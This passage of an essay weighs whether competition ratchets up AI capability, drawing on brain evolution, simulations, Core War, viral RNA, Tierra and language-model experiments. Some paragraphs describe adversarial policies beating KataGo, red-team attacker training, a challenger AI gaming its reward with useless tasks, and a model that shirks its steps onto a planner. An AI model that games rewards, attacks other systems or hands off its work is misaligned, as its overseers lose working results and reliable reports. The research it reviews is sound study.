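*The evolution of mammalian brain size* (Smaers, Rothman and colleagues, 2021) instead examined where the relationship between brain and body size had shifted. Its data covered 1,311 living species and 107 extinct ones, which fell into 30 groups with distinct relationships. The five groups with the largest brains relative to body size were elephants, great apes, humans and their extinct relatives, toothed whales, and oceanic dolphins. They reached that position in very different ways. Elephants' bodies became far larger and their brains grew even faster, while dolphins' brains grew as their bodies shrank.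 All five groups may have appeared within the last 23 million years or so. In bats, marsupials and several groups of small mammals, brain size fell disproportionately.

The two teams disagree about how brain size relates to body size. Smaers and colleagues fitted straight lines (on logarithmic scales) whose slopes differ between groups. Venditti and colleagues found that one curve for all mammals fits better than a separate line for each order, which would make many of the apparent differences in slope a side effect of body size. They didn't test the curve against the 30 groups specifically. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, have since found similar curves in data on 4,679 species from seven classes of animals. Neither team's results show a rise across mammals in general, so the dispute has limited bearing on the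 ratchet claim.

Relative brain size may also be the wrong thing to measure. Smaers and colleagues compare the polar bear with the California sea lion, which has a similar average body size but a brain half as large. The sea lion has 3.6 times more volume than the polar bear in the regions associated with higher cognition, relative to the regions that handle basic functions. A trend in brain size among carnivores is therefore weak evidence of a trend in their intelligence.

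Primates remain the best case for a ratchet. The 2026 paper *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* describes a "ratcheted effect" in which primates moving into habitats with more predators first evolved larger bodies. Later lineages built on those changes and evolved larger brains, which let them rely on living in larger groups for protection. If this is right, gains lasted and made further gains possible. But the pressure came from predators, and the switch from larger bodies to larger brains took about two million years in one group and eight million in another.

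### Evolution with selection switched off

Researchers can rerun a simulation of evolution without natural selection, but they can't rerun history to see how large mammals' brains would have become without it. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, used a simulated world called Polyworld, where 90 to 300 agents look for food, mate, and sometimes kill and eat one another. A small neural network controls each agent. The agent inherits the network's design from its parents, with mutations, and the connections also change as it learns.

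The researchers tracked a measure of neural complexity:

*C*(*X*) = *H*(*X*) − Σ *H*(*xᵢ* | *X* − *xᵢ*)

*H*(*X*) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the whole network's activity. Each term in the sum is the unpredictability that remains in one neuron when the activity of all the others is known. *C* is zero if the neurons act independently, because the sum then equals *H*(*X*), and it is also zero if nothing in the network ever changes. High values require activity that is both varied and coordinated.

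For every normal run, the researchers made a twin with the same starting population. Whenever an agent was born or died in the normal run, the same happened in the twin, but there the program chose at random which agents reproduced or died. Both populations therefore had the same size and a similar amount of mutation, but in the twin an agent's behavior had no effect on its survival or reproduction. There were ten pairs, and each run lasted 30,000 time steps, or roughly 400 generations.

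For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose significantly faster with selection than without it. The starting agents were too simple to sustain their population, so they had to improve or die out. Then complexity under selection leveled off. The runs without selection caught up at around step 7,000 and stayed ahead from about step 8,000 to the end, finishing with an average complexity of about 0.33, compared with 0.275 under selection. The researchers conclude that the agents had reached a "good enough" solution, after which most changes were harmful and selection removed them.

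The plateau is more informative because, as Yaeger explains, the team had removed the energy requirement for neurons and connections, so larger networks used no extra energy, although actions still did. The third premise of the ratchet argument can therefore fail even when greater capability takes no extra energy to run. The agents were still competing for food and mates, but by about step 4,000 they had spread themselves across the two food patches roughly in proportion to the food there, and a more complex brain could add little more benefit in such a simple world.

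The plateau ended in three of the ten runs, where complexity rose again after step 20,000 to about the level of the neutral runs. Other runs might have done the same with more time. The experiment covered only four hundred generations in one simple world, which is too little to establish how long a good-enough solution lasts.

Complexity in Polyworld rose further without selection than with it. This is consistent with *Biology's First Law* (McShea and Brandon, 2010), which argues that complexity tends to increase, on average, when no force or constraint prevents it, and that selection can oppose this tendency. The first networks were also nearly as simple as the program allowed, so complexity had little room to fall. The extra complexity wasn't useful, and agents in the neutral runs never learned to distribute themselves across the food. When the researchers rewarded complexity directly,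 it reached about 0.9, but many agents spent their time turning in tight circles and ignoring food.

Complexity and ability are still related. In *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013) evolved simple agents to run through a maze and found that the minimum complexity for a given level of fitness rose with fitness. A certain amount of complexity is therefore necessary for an agent to be good, but not sufficient.

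Richer environments may raise the level that is good enough. In *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, Auerbach and Bongard (2014) evolved virtual bodies for locomotion, and the bodies became more complex than chance would predict. When selection penalized complexity, more complex bodies evolved in complex environments than in a simple one. Yaeger and colleagues expected brains to become more complex in a richer Polyworld too, but had not tested this.

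### Two versions of the ratchet claim

The frontier version of the ratchet claim is that open competition reliably raises the general capability of the most capable AI system in existence. The typical version is that it does so for the kind of system that performs most of the work.

Maximum capability could rise without average capability rising, and vice versa. The best system might improve every year while most work went to small, cheap models that stayed much the same. Or the frontier might stall while older frontier systems became cheap enough for everyone to use. Warnings about what a single exceptionally capable system could do depend only on a rising maximum, while a forecast that ordinary AI agents throughout the economy will outwit the people supervising them depends on a rising average.

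A rising record is weak evidence for the frontier version. The best of a thousand attempts will usually beat the best of ten, even if the average attempt is no better. And because developers can store a model, the record need never fall. The comparison with a random walk is limited, though, because developers deliberately try to build better systems. The main rival explanation for a rising frontier is therefore money and effort that might have been there without competition, rather than chance. Good evidence would show that successors to frontier systems gain ability across many kinds of task, and that developers facing strong rivals improve their systems faster than developers with similar resources and weaker rivals.

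To test the claim about the typical system, researchers would have to weight each system by how much work it does, so usage figures are more relevant than release announcements or test records. They would also have to separate the effect of customers' choices from that of developers' upgrades, since upgrades can raise the average even while selection favors less capable systems.

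## How the form of competition changes what evolves

The agents in Polyworld stopped becoming more complex while they were still competing for food and mates. Tougher rivals sometimes force agents to keep improving, so a defender of the ratchet claim could argue that the competition in Polyworld was too mild. In other contests, tougher rivals make decisions cruder, because an agent that takes time to think loses the prize to one that doesn't.

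### Agents in a hurry

A hermit crab that finds an empty shell when it is alone inspects it carefully before moving in. If another crab is nearby, a long inspection gives the rival time to take the shell. *The Janus face of Darwinian competition* (Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig, 2015) simulated this problem. Each agent held an urn whose average value it knew, and could draw samples from another urn whose average it did not know. The averages ranged from 1 to 4, and a single draw could be far from the average. After each draw, the agent kept its own urn, took the other one or drew again, up to 100 times. Its score was the average value of the urn it ended up with, and drawing more samples did not lower that score.

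The researchers compared three forms of competition. Under indirect competition, each agent chose alone, and the only competition was that higher earners had more offspring. Under direct competition, two agents each had their own urn and sampled a shared third urn. The game ended as soon as one of them decided, and the slower agent had to keep its own urn. Under extreme competition, there was no third urn. Each agent sampled its rival's urn, and the first to decide could swap urns with its rival.

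Each population contained 1,024 agents. At every step, mutated offspring of high earners replaced 1% of the population. The researchers ran each form of competition 100 times, for 500,000 steps a run.

Under indirect competition, the agents evolved to sample often, and to sample more when the draws were noisier. They earned 3.12 on average, out of a possible 3.33. Under direct competition, they sampled less, adjusted less to noise, and earned 3.01 out of a possible 3.125. Under extreme competition, they took one sample, the minimum, however noisy the draws were. They earned 2.49, about the same as the 2.5 earned by choosing at random.

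The figure of 2.49 exaggerates the failure. Two agents shared two urns, so one agent's gain was the other's loss, and the average had to be about 2.5 however well they chose. In the other two forms, good choices could raise the average by leaving the worst urn unclaimed. Two other findings are better evidence that the agents under extreme competition lacked skill. They took a single sample even when one draw revealed little, and when the researchers played them against randomly generated strategies, they chose about as badly as those strategies did.

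A small example shows why speed displaced accuracy. Suppose an agent that decides now picks the better of two urns 70% of the time, and one more sample would raise this to 80%. If its rival decides first, also with 70% accuracy, the agent gets the better urn only in the 30% of cases where the rival is wrong. Let *q* be the chance that the rival decides first. Leaving ties aside, an agent that waits gets the better urn with probability:

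0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q* = 0.8 − 0.5*q*

This is higher than 0.7 only if *q* is below 20%. An agent with no rival should always take the extra sample. But once some agents start to hurry, *q* rises for the others, so hurrying spreads.

Hintze and colleagues stress that each population evolved the best strategy for its own environment. Under extreme competition, selection worked against careful sampling. They conclude that modest competition improves cognition and too much harms it. However, the three forms of competition differ in kind as well as intensity. An agent under indirect competition had more than a thousand competitors but still benefited from being careful, because none of them could interrupt it.

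People behave in much the same way. In *To act fast or to bide time?*, Markant, Phillips and colleagues had pairs of online participants play eight games, choosing between two options for money. An option usually produced between −20 and 20 points, but one time in five it produced between −200 and 200, so a player who had not seen the rare result knew little about the option's value. When partners could not affect each other's choices, players sampled the options 5.1 times on average before choosing. When the first player to choose an option made it unavailable to the other, they sampled 2.1 times. Competing players saw neither option's rare result in 65% of games, compared with 40% for the others.

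The players seem to have learned to rush. In the first game, the first partner to stop sampling had taken about as many samples with competition as without it. Competing players then sampled less from game to game, and were especially likely to cut back after an opponent had chosen before them. Competition's effect on their choices is less certain. The first player to choose picked the better option in 68% of competitive games and 78% of noncompetitive games, but this overall difference was not statistically significant.

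### Slack

Competition can also eliminate variants that would have become useful later. *Studies On Slack*, an essay by Scott Alexander, describes hypothetical animals whose eyes would have to evolve in three parts, one at a time. Each part requires the animal to eat 1% more food, and none is useful until the animal has all three. If the fittest animal always wins, an animal with one part loses to one with none, and eyes never evolve. If natural disasters, isolation or a sudden glut of food often make survival a matter of luck, a few animals with one part may last long enough to have descendants with two.

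Alexander calls this relief from competition "slack," a term from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Too much slack doesn't help either, because a complete eye would not spread if fitness made no difference.

In small populations, chance plays a larger part, relative to selection, in which variants spread. According to a standard formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, a new variant with a 1% disadvantage eventually takes over a population of 100 about once in 320 attempts, and a population of 1,000 about once in 24 billion.

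Biologists have tested the idea by comparing populations of different sizes. Rozen, Habets and colleagues (2008), in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes*, let small and large populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolve on simple or complex mixtures of nutrients. On the simple mixture, small populations did worse because they produce fewer useful mutations. On the complex mixture, small populations could reach higher fitness than large ones. In the large populations, whichever mutation helped most at the time predictably spread, which can lead to a dead end. In the simulations of *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, populations of intermediate size also did better than large ones when the fitness landscape had many peaks, but the advantage disappeared as the landscape became smoother.

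Slack does not always help, even on a landscape with several peaks. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* examined eight such landscapes measured in experiments. Larger populations generally did better in all eight, and performance clearly peaked at an intermediate size in only two. Dividing a population may work better than shrinking it. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability*, a study of antibodies, found that limiting migration between parts of a population helped it escape minor peaks sooner.

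No animal can give itself slack, because one that competes less hard loses to its neighbors. *Studies On Slack* argues that slack can survive where there are two levels of competition and the upper level sets rules for the lower. Universities, for example, compete for a reputation for good research, which gives them a reason to offer tenure. Tenure lets a researcher spend years on a project that produces nothing at first.

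Software developers can create slack by keeping old versions. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code, stores earlier agents in an archive, and can build a new agent from any of them. When the researchers removed the archive, so that the system always built on its latest agent, it made very little progress on a test of programming problems. Because an agent with a poor score may still have good descendants, a related system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates agents by how well their descendants perform, according to the survey in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). Harris's lineage exponent is based on the same idea.

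### Programs that fight for memory

Some of the best evidence for the ratchet claim comes from arms races, in which each side's improvement makes further improvement more valuable to the other. Biologists have a related idea, the Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that a species must keep evolving just to maintain its position against others that are evolving too.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) staged such a race in Core War, a 1984 programming game. Short programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash one another, for instance by writing a fatal instruction where an opponent is about to run its code. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them, and the researchers' software kept the versions that fought best.

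The researchers began by evolving warriors against each of 294 human designs separately. For 283 of the designs, at least one evolved warrior could win or tie, but the average evolved warrior could beat or tie only 27.9% of the designs. Selection against a single opponent had produced warriors that specialized in beating it.

The researchers then ran the competition in rounds, starting from 96 different human designs. In each round, the language model evolved a new warrior against earlier champions of the same line, and the best one became the next champion. The researchers measured generality by counting how many of 317 human designs each champion beat or tied. Average generality rose over the rounds, and one evolved warrior beat 80% of the human designs outright.

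Generality rose even when each new warrior faced only the previous champion. But a warrior that faces only the latest champion can lose its defense against an earlier one without penalty, so the population may rediscover strategies it had abandoned. When new warriors faced up to ten past champions instead of one, the number of cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, fell by 77%.

Variety also helped within each round. The software sorted warriors by how much memory they used and how many copies of themselves they ran at once, and kept the best of each type. When the researchers made all the warriors compete for a single place instead, the results were worse, especially in later rounds. Keeping the best of each type is another case of slack, since a mediocre warrior of an unusual type could survive long enough to lead to a strong one.

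The result is good evidence that changing opponents can favor generalists over specialists. However, each round started from the earlier champions, so later warriors also came from more total search, which may explain part of the rise. The warriors' behavior changed less with each round. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of a growing list of opponents.

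Generality here means beating more opponents at one game, which is much narrower than general capability. The researchers also deliberately preserved the defeated champions. In open competition, losers tend to disappear, which removes the pressure to remain able to beat them.

### When beating the champion is not progress

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains mathematically why cycles occur. It proves that any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, every player has a rating, and the margin of victory is the difference between the two players' ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's advantages over some opponents cancel out its disadvantages against others, as in rock-paper-scissors.

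Suppose players A, B and C have ratings of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose also that B's style counters A's, C's counters B's and A's counters C's, and that each counter is worth *s* points. B then beats A by 1 + *s*, C beats B by 1 + *s*, and C's margin over A is 2 − *s*. If *s* is 1, C beats both of the others, so a program that always trains to beat the latest champion improves from A to B to C. If *s* is 3, A beats C by one point, so the program can move from C back to A. It is then back at its starting rating, even though it beat its opponent at every step.

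The same thing can happen in self-play if a program trains only against its own latest version. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend training against a varied population instead, and this worked much better than self-play in two highly cyclic games about dividing limited resources.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) gave a reason to think that cycles matter less as players improve. They examined nine games and pictured each as a spinning top, with skill as the height and the number of cycles as the width. Cycles were rare among the worst players, common among middling ones and rare again near the top. The strongest players have few weaknesses for an opponent's style to exploit, so skill decides most of their games. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. If most contests are like this, an arms race might cycle for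 a while and then produce steady gains in skill.

Games also differ in how much strategies cycle during self-play, and tying a program to its past play is worthwhile only where there are cycles to prevent. *GARIP* (2026) tested ordinary self-play in six games, along with a version that tied the program to a running average of its own past play. The tie helped in the five games where ordinary self-play failed to settle. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, ordinary self-play improved steadily and the tie made the program weaker.

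### Flaws in superhuman Go programs

An attack on KataGo suggests that cycles persist even among the best Go programs, where they had seemed to disappear. KataGo learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring.

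The attacker lost even to amateurs, so KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues present this cycle as evidence against the idea that contests between very strong players depend almost entirely on skill. But the spinning top picture may still be right, and KataGo, though superhuman, may be a long way from the tip.

An arms race did not remove the flaw. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker searched for a winning strategy and the defender then trained against it. Given enough time to search, the final defender beat all the earlier attackers. But a newly trained attacker, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against it even when the defender searched enough to play at a superhuman level. The attacker used another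 version of the ring trick, which people can easily learn to spot. The defender had apparently learned to stop particular attacks without learning how to counter the trick in general.

The race did bring some progress, because the final defender was harder to beat than the original when it could search for longer. Tseng and colleagues also tried a different kind of neural network, which had the same weakness. They suspect self-play itself is the cause, since a program that plays only against an opponent with its own strength and habits may never explore positions that both misjudge.

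More varied training seems to reduce such flaws without eliminating them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a player trained on its own with players trained by two-player methods, including some that use a league of opponents. Nearly all of the second group were harder to exploit, but a new player trained against any one of them eventually won more than half its games. Language models also benefit from changing opponents. In *GPT-Red* (2026), models became better at resisting malicious instructions when the attackers kept improving during training than when they stayed the same.

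### Variety, time and who can take the prize

Varied opponents make narrow tricks less effective, but facing them helps only if beating them requires learning something useful. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyzes a system in which one AI, the challenger, sets programming tasks for another, the solver. The challenger gets the most reward when the solver succeeds rarely but not never. A clever enough challenger can produce that success rate with tasks that teach the solver nothing, and then progress stops. Hard competition between AI systems could similarly reward them for obstructing one another instead of doing better work.

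Time is another condition, and faster computers do not necessarily provide more of it. If the deadline is fixed, as when a customer wants a report by Friday, an agent that can examine ten times as many options per second can be more careful. But if the agent must act before its quickest rival, and the rival's computer is also ten times faster, neither has time to consider more options than before.

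Severe scarcity can also leave too little time for complicated behavior. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, placed 16 language-model agents in a simulated world and varied how much food each needed per turn. The agents completed 11 or 12 trades at the lowest requirement in the main series, 29 at a medium one and 8 at the highest, where nearly all of them soon died. This is weak evidence, since most settings had only one run and the number of trades is a poor measure of ability.

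How much a competitor hurries should also depend on what it loses by coming second. Markant and colleagues tested this by giving pairs of players four options instead of two, which left the slower player three options to choose from instead of one. Depending on the feedback players received, the average number of samples was 1.5 to 1.8 with two options and 2.4 to 2.8 with four. The extra options reduced the rush but did not end it, since the first player to choose had often still seen no rare result.

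People who buy work from AI agents can directly influence whether those agents compete on quality or speed. If a customer sends the same job to several agents, waits for all the answers and pays for the best one, each agent has a reason to be careful. Paying for the first acceptable answer gives them a reason to hurry instead.

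## What is lost when copying is rewarded or abilities can be borrowed

Customers who pay for the first acceptable answer reward speed, but they still require some quality. When competition rewards only fast copying, any part of a competitor that doesn't help it copy itself is a burden and can be lost. A competitor can also lose an ability it no longer needs because a neighbor supplies what that ability provided. Both kinds of loss can happen even when competition is intense.

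### Viral RNA in a test tube

In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) tested what would happen to RNA molecules if the only demand on them was to multiply as fast as possible. They used the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. In nature this RNA must carry the genes for the virus's coat and for part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. In the test tube the researchers supplied the enzyme, so the RNA needed only the sequences that let the enzyme recognize and copy it.

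In one experiment, researchers let an enzyme copy RNA for 20 minutes, moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and did this 74 times. They gradually cut the time to five minutes, which favored the molecules that the enzyme could copy fastest. After the fourth transfer, the new RNA could no longer infect bacteria. By the 74th, the molecules had lost 83% of their original length. The enzyme now produced RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight, and because each molecule was only 17% as long, the number of molecules grew about 15 times as fast (2.6/0.17). According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of its original genes.

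Selection in these tubes could also produce new abilities if they helped with copying. The same review reports that when Spiegelman's group added a little ethidium bromide, which partly blocks copying, the RNA acquired three mutations within 25 transfers and became more resistant to it.

Molecules can lose the genes even when researchers don't supply the enzyme. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* describes a later system in which the enzyme came from a replicase gene carried by the RNA itself. The population therefore needed the gene, but molecules without an intact copy still appeared and replicated using enzyme that others had provided.

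### Programs that borrow code

Parasites also appeared in Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built to study evolution. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he started it with one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Its descendants shared a memory of 60,000 instructions and took turns using the processor. When the memory filled, the system deleted programs, starting with the oldest and the most error-prone. Occasional random errors mutated the programs.

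One such error could make a program miscalculate its own length and copy only its first 45 instructions. The shortened offspring had no copying routine, but Tierra let programs run one another's code without overwriting it, so the offspring could use the routine of a longer neighbor. This parasite had less to copy, so it multiplied faster than its host. Parasites could not take over, because once hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach and died out. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

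An arms race followed. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, but a parasite of 51 instructions got around the resistance. Other long programs captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. The programs that evolved next had 61 instructions and could reproduce only beside others like themselves, and cheats of 27 instructions invaded them. Ray designed none of these ingenious tactics, but most of the winners were shorter than the ancestor and did nothing except reproduce.

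How Ray divided processor time determined whether short programs won. Giving every program equal time favored short ones. When time was proportional to length, programs stayed near 80 instructions for at least 178 million computation steps, then programs of about 400 to 800 instructions abruptly replaced them. When the rule favored long programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. The results show that programs competing for the same memory can evolve to be shorter or longer depending on how much extra length disadvantages them, although length isn't the same as capability.

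Parasites also protected variety. With mutation turned off, Ray ran programs of 20 different lengths together. After 30 million steps, only the eight shortest kinds remained. With a parasite present, 15 of the original kinds survived.

### Language models that reproduce

Arend Hintze, who led the simulation of agents that learned to hurry, has now run similar experiments on language models. In the main experiments of *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), each model writes out a program that serves as its genome. The program trains a new model to write the same program, and errors in the writing are mutations. These models have between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, whereas commercial language models have billions.

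Hintze followed three lineages, keeping the better offspring at each step. The first succeeded by copying itself accurately and with little computation. The computation needed for one copy fell from 60 TFLOP (trillion arithmetic operations) to 0.0026, a more than 20,000-fold reduction. The lineage also lost its attention layer, the component that lets a language model relate different parts of a text to one another. Language models rely on attention to handle text they have never seen, but reciting one fixed text requires only a record of which character goes where. The genome also contained a short story with no function, and deletions cut it from 2,141 characters to 1,282, which reduced the computation needed for every later copy.

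The second lineage carried 100 facts, and Hintze tested whether the models could answer questions about them. Answering correctly didn't affect which offspring survived, so models with damaged facts did as well as models with intact ones, and the facts slowly decayed. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated, but the model still answered 84 of the questions, so some mutated facts remained usable. The lineage never found a more efficient way to copy itself, so pressure for efficiency doesn't explain the loss.

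The third lineage was selected on its score in a simple game, in which a player with a blind spot has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The score rose from 0.475, about what a random player gets, to a perfect 1.0 in 107 steps. The resources used for copying didn't affect selection, and a mutation at step 2 doubled them. At step 97, another mutation damaged the code that generated new variants of the player. That code could no longer write three of the 12 possible moves, so the lineage lost some of its capacity to improve further even as it got better at the game.

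The result is good evidence that selection can build a rewarded skill in such a lineage, but weak evidence about general capability. The skill was a 64-entry table that the language model stored and copied, and separate software used the table to play the game. Hintze describes the product as a very small, narrow machine.

In another experiment, Hintze chose the parents of each generation in a population of 100 solely by how few resources they had used to develop. By generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model had taken 99 of the 100 places. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. When success depended on leaving offspring that could themselves reproduce, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations. The extinction therefore illustrates the danger of selecting on a single measure. In open competition, a sterile mutant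 would die out without causing the rest of the population to die out.

Evolving large models this way is still too expensive. Hintze trained a newly built model on samples of output from Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters and is tiny by commercial standards. After about two days on a data-center chip, the new model had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Producing a population of 100 better-taught models would take about four and a half years on one high-end consumer graphics card.

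### The Black Queen hypothesis

The Tierra parasites lost their copying routine because they could use a neighbor's. *The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) proposes that microbes routinely lose functions in the same way. The name comes from the card game Hearts, where players try to avoid ending up with the queen of spades, though someone has to hold it. A biological function is like that card if performing it uses up resources, the community needs it, and its benefits leak out to neighbors. Each organism then does better by dropping the function, as long as others keep it.

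The main example is *Prochlorococcus*, one of the most abundant photosynthetic organisms in the ocean. Sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide in seawater. In sterile water, enough can build up within hours to kill *Prochlorococcus*. Its relatives make an enzyme that destroys peroxide, but *Prochlorococcus* has lost the gene for it. It survives because peroxide passes easily through cell membranes, so neighbors that break it down to protect themselves also remove it from the surrounding water.

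Losing the gene saves *Prochlorococcus* about 0.2% of its iron, which is scarce in parts of the ocean. Morris and colleagues compare this benefit, *B*, with the cost, *C*, of being less protected. If a cell without any protection can't grow, and growth rises in proportion to protection, then:

*C* = (protection needed − protection received)/protection needed

The loss spreads if *B* is greater than *C*. If *B* is 0.002, neighbors must supply more than 99.8% of the protection a cell needs. Morris and colleagues calculate that where they do, even this small saving could let a mutant that doubles about once a day make up 99% of the world's *Prochlorococcus* in under 125 years.

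As more organisms drop the function, the supply shrinks and *C* rises, until any further loss would do more harm than good. By then, only a minority of organisms, the "helpers," still performs the function. The review *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* calls them passive because they help others only as a side effect of helping themselves.

The condition about supply is hard to meet. In *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, Ramesh, Fara and colleagues (2026) placed *E. coli* mutants that couldn't make a particular amino acid among ordinary cells that could. Living on what leaked from their neighbors, the mutants grew at 0.23 per hour, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary cells. They did even worse when clustered together, because they competed for the same leakage. Losing the ability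 to make the amino acid was an advantage only when the researchers added plenty of it to the medium, where the mutants grew at 0.90 per hour and the ordinary cells at 0.84.

Keeping every function can also be worthwhile if conditions change suddenly. *The pan-genome as a shared genomic resource* points out that a microbe with all of them grows more slowly but still has everything it needs if a disaster kills most of the community.

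### AI agents that can borrow abilities

AI agents can look up facts, run a calculator, or send a hard question to a stronger model. By analogy with the microbes, competition might favor agents that can do less on their own, but the AI experiments described below test only parts of this idea.

Suppose, for illustration, that keeping an ability adds 0.01 to the cost of every task, and buying the same help from a stronger model costs 0.50 each time. Buying is cheaper if fewer than 2% of tasks need the ability. If the price of help drops to 0.10, the threshold rises to 10%. Cheap, dependable help should therefore favor smaller agents, for the same reason that the added amino acid favored the mutants.

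In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models to look up specific facts in a database instead of memorizing them. Their model with 382 million parameters scored 31.9 for factual accuracy when writing biographies, compared with 14.0 for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0 for Llama 2, which has about 18 times as many parameters. The models that used a database did as well as ordinary ones on general tests of language understanding. A later model from the same group, described in *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has 360 million parameters and predicts text better than a model of the same size trained on 40 times as much data.

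People made these design choices, so the models don't show that competition would produce the same result, but they do show that the savings are real. The model holds less information on its own but more when combined with the database. A forecast of what AI systems can accomplish should count the combination, but the combination fails if the database becomes unavailable.

Two language models trained together can also divide the work badly. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines a method in which one model plans and the other reasons through the steps. After training, the second model often wrote nothing at intermediate steps and left the work to the planner, and this led to wrong answers. Instructions against trivial responses only partly fixed the problem. The second model was clearly relying on the first, but it may still have had the ability it wasn't using.

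More capable agents don't necessarily rely more on their own judgment. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents built on Qwen models could consult a specialist network about a classification problem. Those with 3 billion or more parameters agreed with it at least 97% of the time, while a smaller model that also used the tool agreed less often. The effect was weaker in other model families. If an agent accepts whatever a tool returns, its own skill at the task no longer affects the outcome, so competition can't maintain it.

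But learning to use a tool need not weaken a model. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports that one model scored 91.6% on a test of school mathematics before learning to use tools and 91.4% afterward without them. A second model went from 85.3% to 85.6%. Performance fell only mildly when the researchers forced the models to call a tool that returned useless output.

The analogy with microbes also breaks down because the ocean microbes that help others get nothing in return, whereas a company that sells access to a powerful model earns money from every agent that depends on it. Borrowing could therefore make the typical agent less capable on its own while funding improvements to the most capable models.

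### Exact copies and retrained ones

AI systems can avoid one of these losses because developers can store and copy trained models exactly. Hintze's models lost facts because every generation had to relearn them from an imperfect text. An exact copy keeps even abilities that nobody has used for years.

However, a lineage of perfect copies can't improve. Hintze also let populations of small models pass on their weights directly, with mutations. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, but in 12 of them a mutation disabled the mutation process, so every later child was identical to its parent, much like the locked copies in Harris's model. Even at lower mutation rates, the models' average score on the block-catching game rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%.

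Developers get around this by copying a model and training the copy further, and real language models do lose abilities in that further training. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models trained to plan with a particular set of tools. On a small test of 100 general multiple-choice questions, a Qwen3 model dropped from 75% to 46%, and a Gemma model from 84% to 67%. The Gemma model missed 21 questions it had previously answered correctly and got right only four it had previously missed.

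*Retaining by Doing* (2025) notes, however, that further training usually degrades a model's earlier abilities without drastically erasing them. In *RL's Razor* (2025), supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, caused substantial forgetting. Reinforcement learning, where the model tries its own answers and learns from the results, caused much less. In experiments on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning also taught the new task faster than reinforcement learning did. A developer racing to release a specialized product may therefore have a reason to choose supervised fine-tuning despite the greater forgetting.

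Storing an ability also costs much less than using it. An ability that costs almost nothing to keep on disk may require a larger network, which the owner pays for each time the model runs. Mills and colleagues froze samples from every stage of their experiment and could regrow the older RNA. But the older RNA would presumably have lost to the short RNA again if they had returned it to the five-minute tubes.

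## When generalists beat specialists

The short RNA that won in the five-minute tubes was an extreme specialist that did one thing, in one kind of tube, faster than its rivals. Competition among AI systems could also produce specialists, even though customers want many different things from AI. One system might be excellent at contracts, another at X-rays and a third at billing complaints, with each useless outside its own job. The fourth premise of the ratchet argument is that this won't happen, because the benefit of further capability goes to systems that are good at many kinds of task.

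People use "specialized AI" to describe several arrangements. One is a narrow model that can do only one kind of task, like a chess engine. Another is a general model put to a narrow use. A company may instruct a large language model to answer only billing questions, but the model could still write a sonnet if someone changed its instructions. A third is a general system with narrow parts, such as an assistant that passes chess positions to a chess engine and sums to a calculator. A market of billing, contract and X-ray agents might look highly specialized even if they all ran on the same general model.

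### The shape of the trade-off

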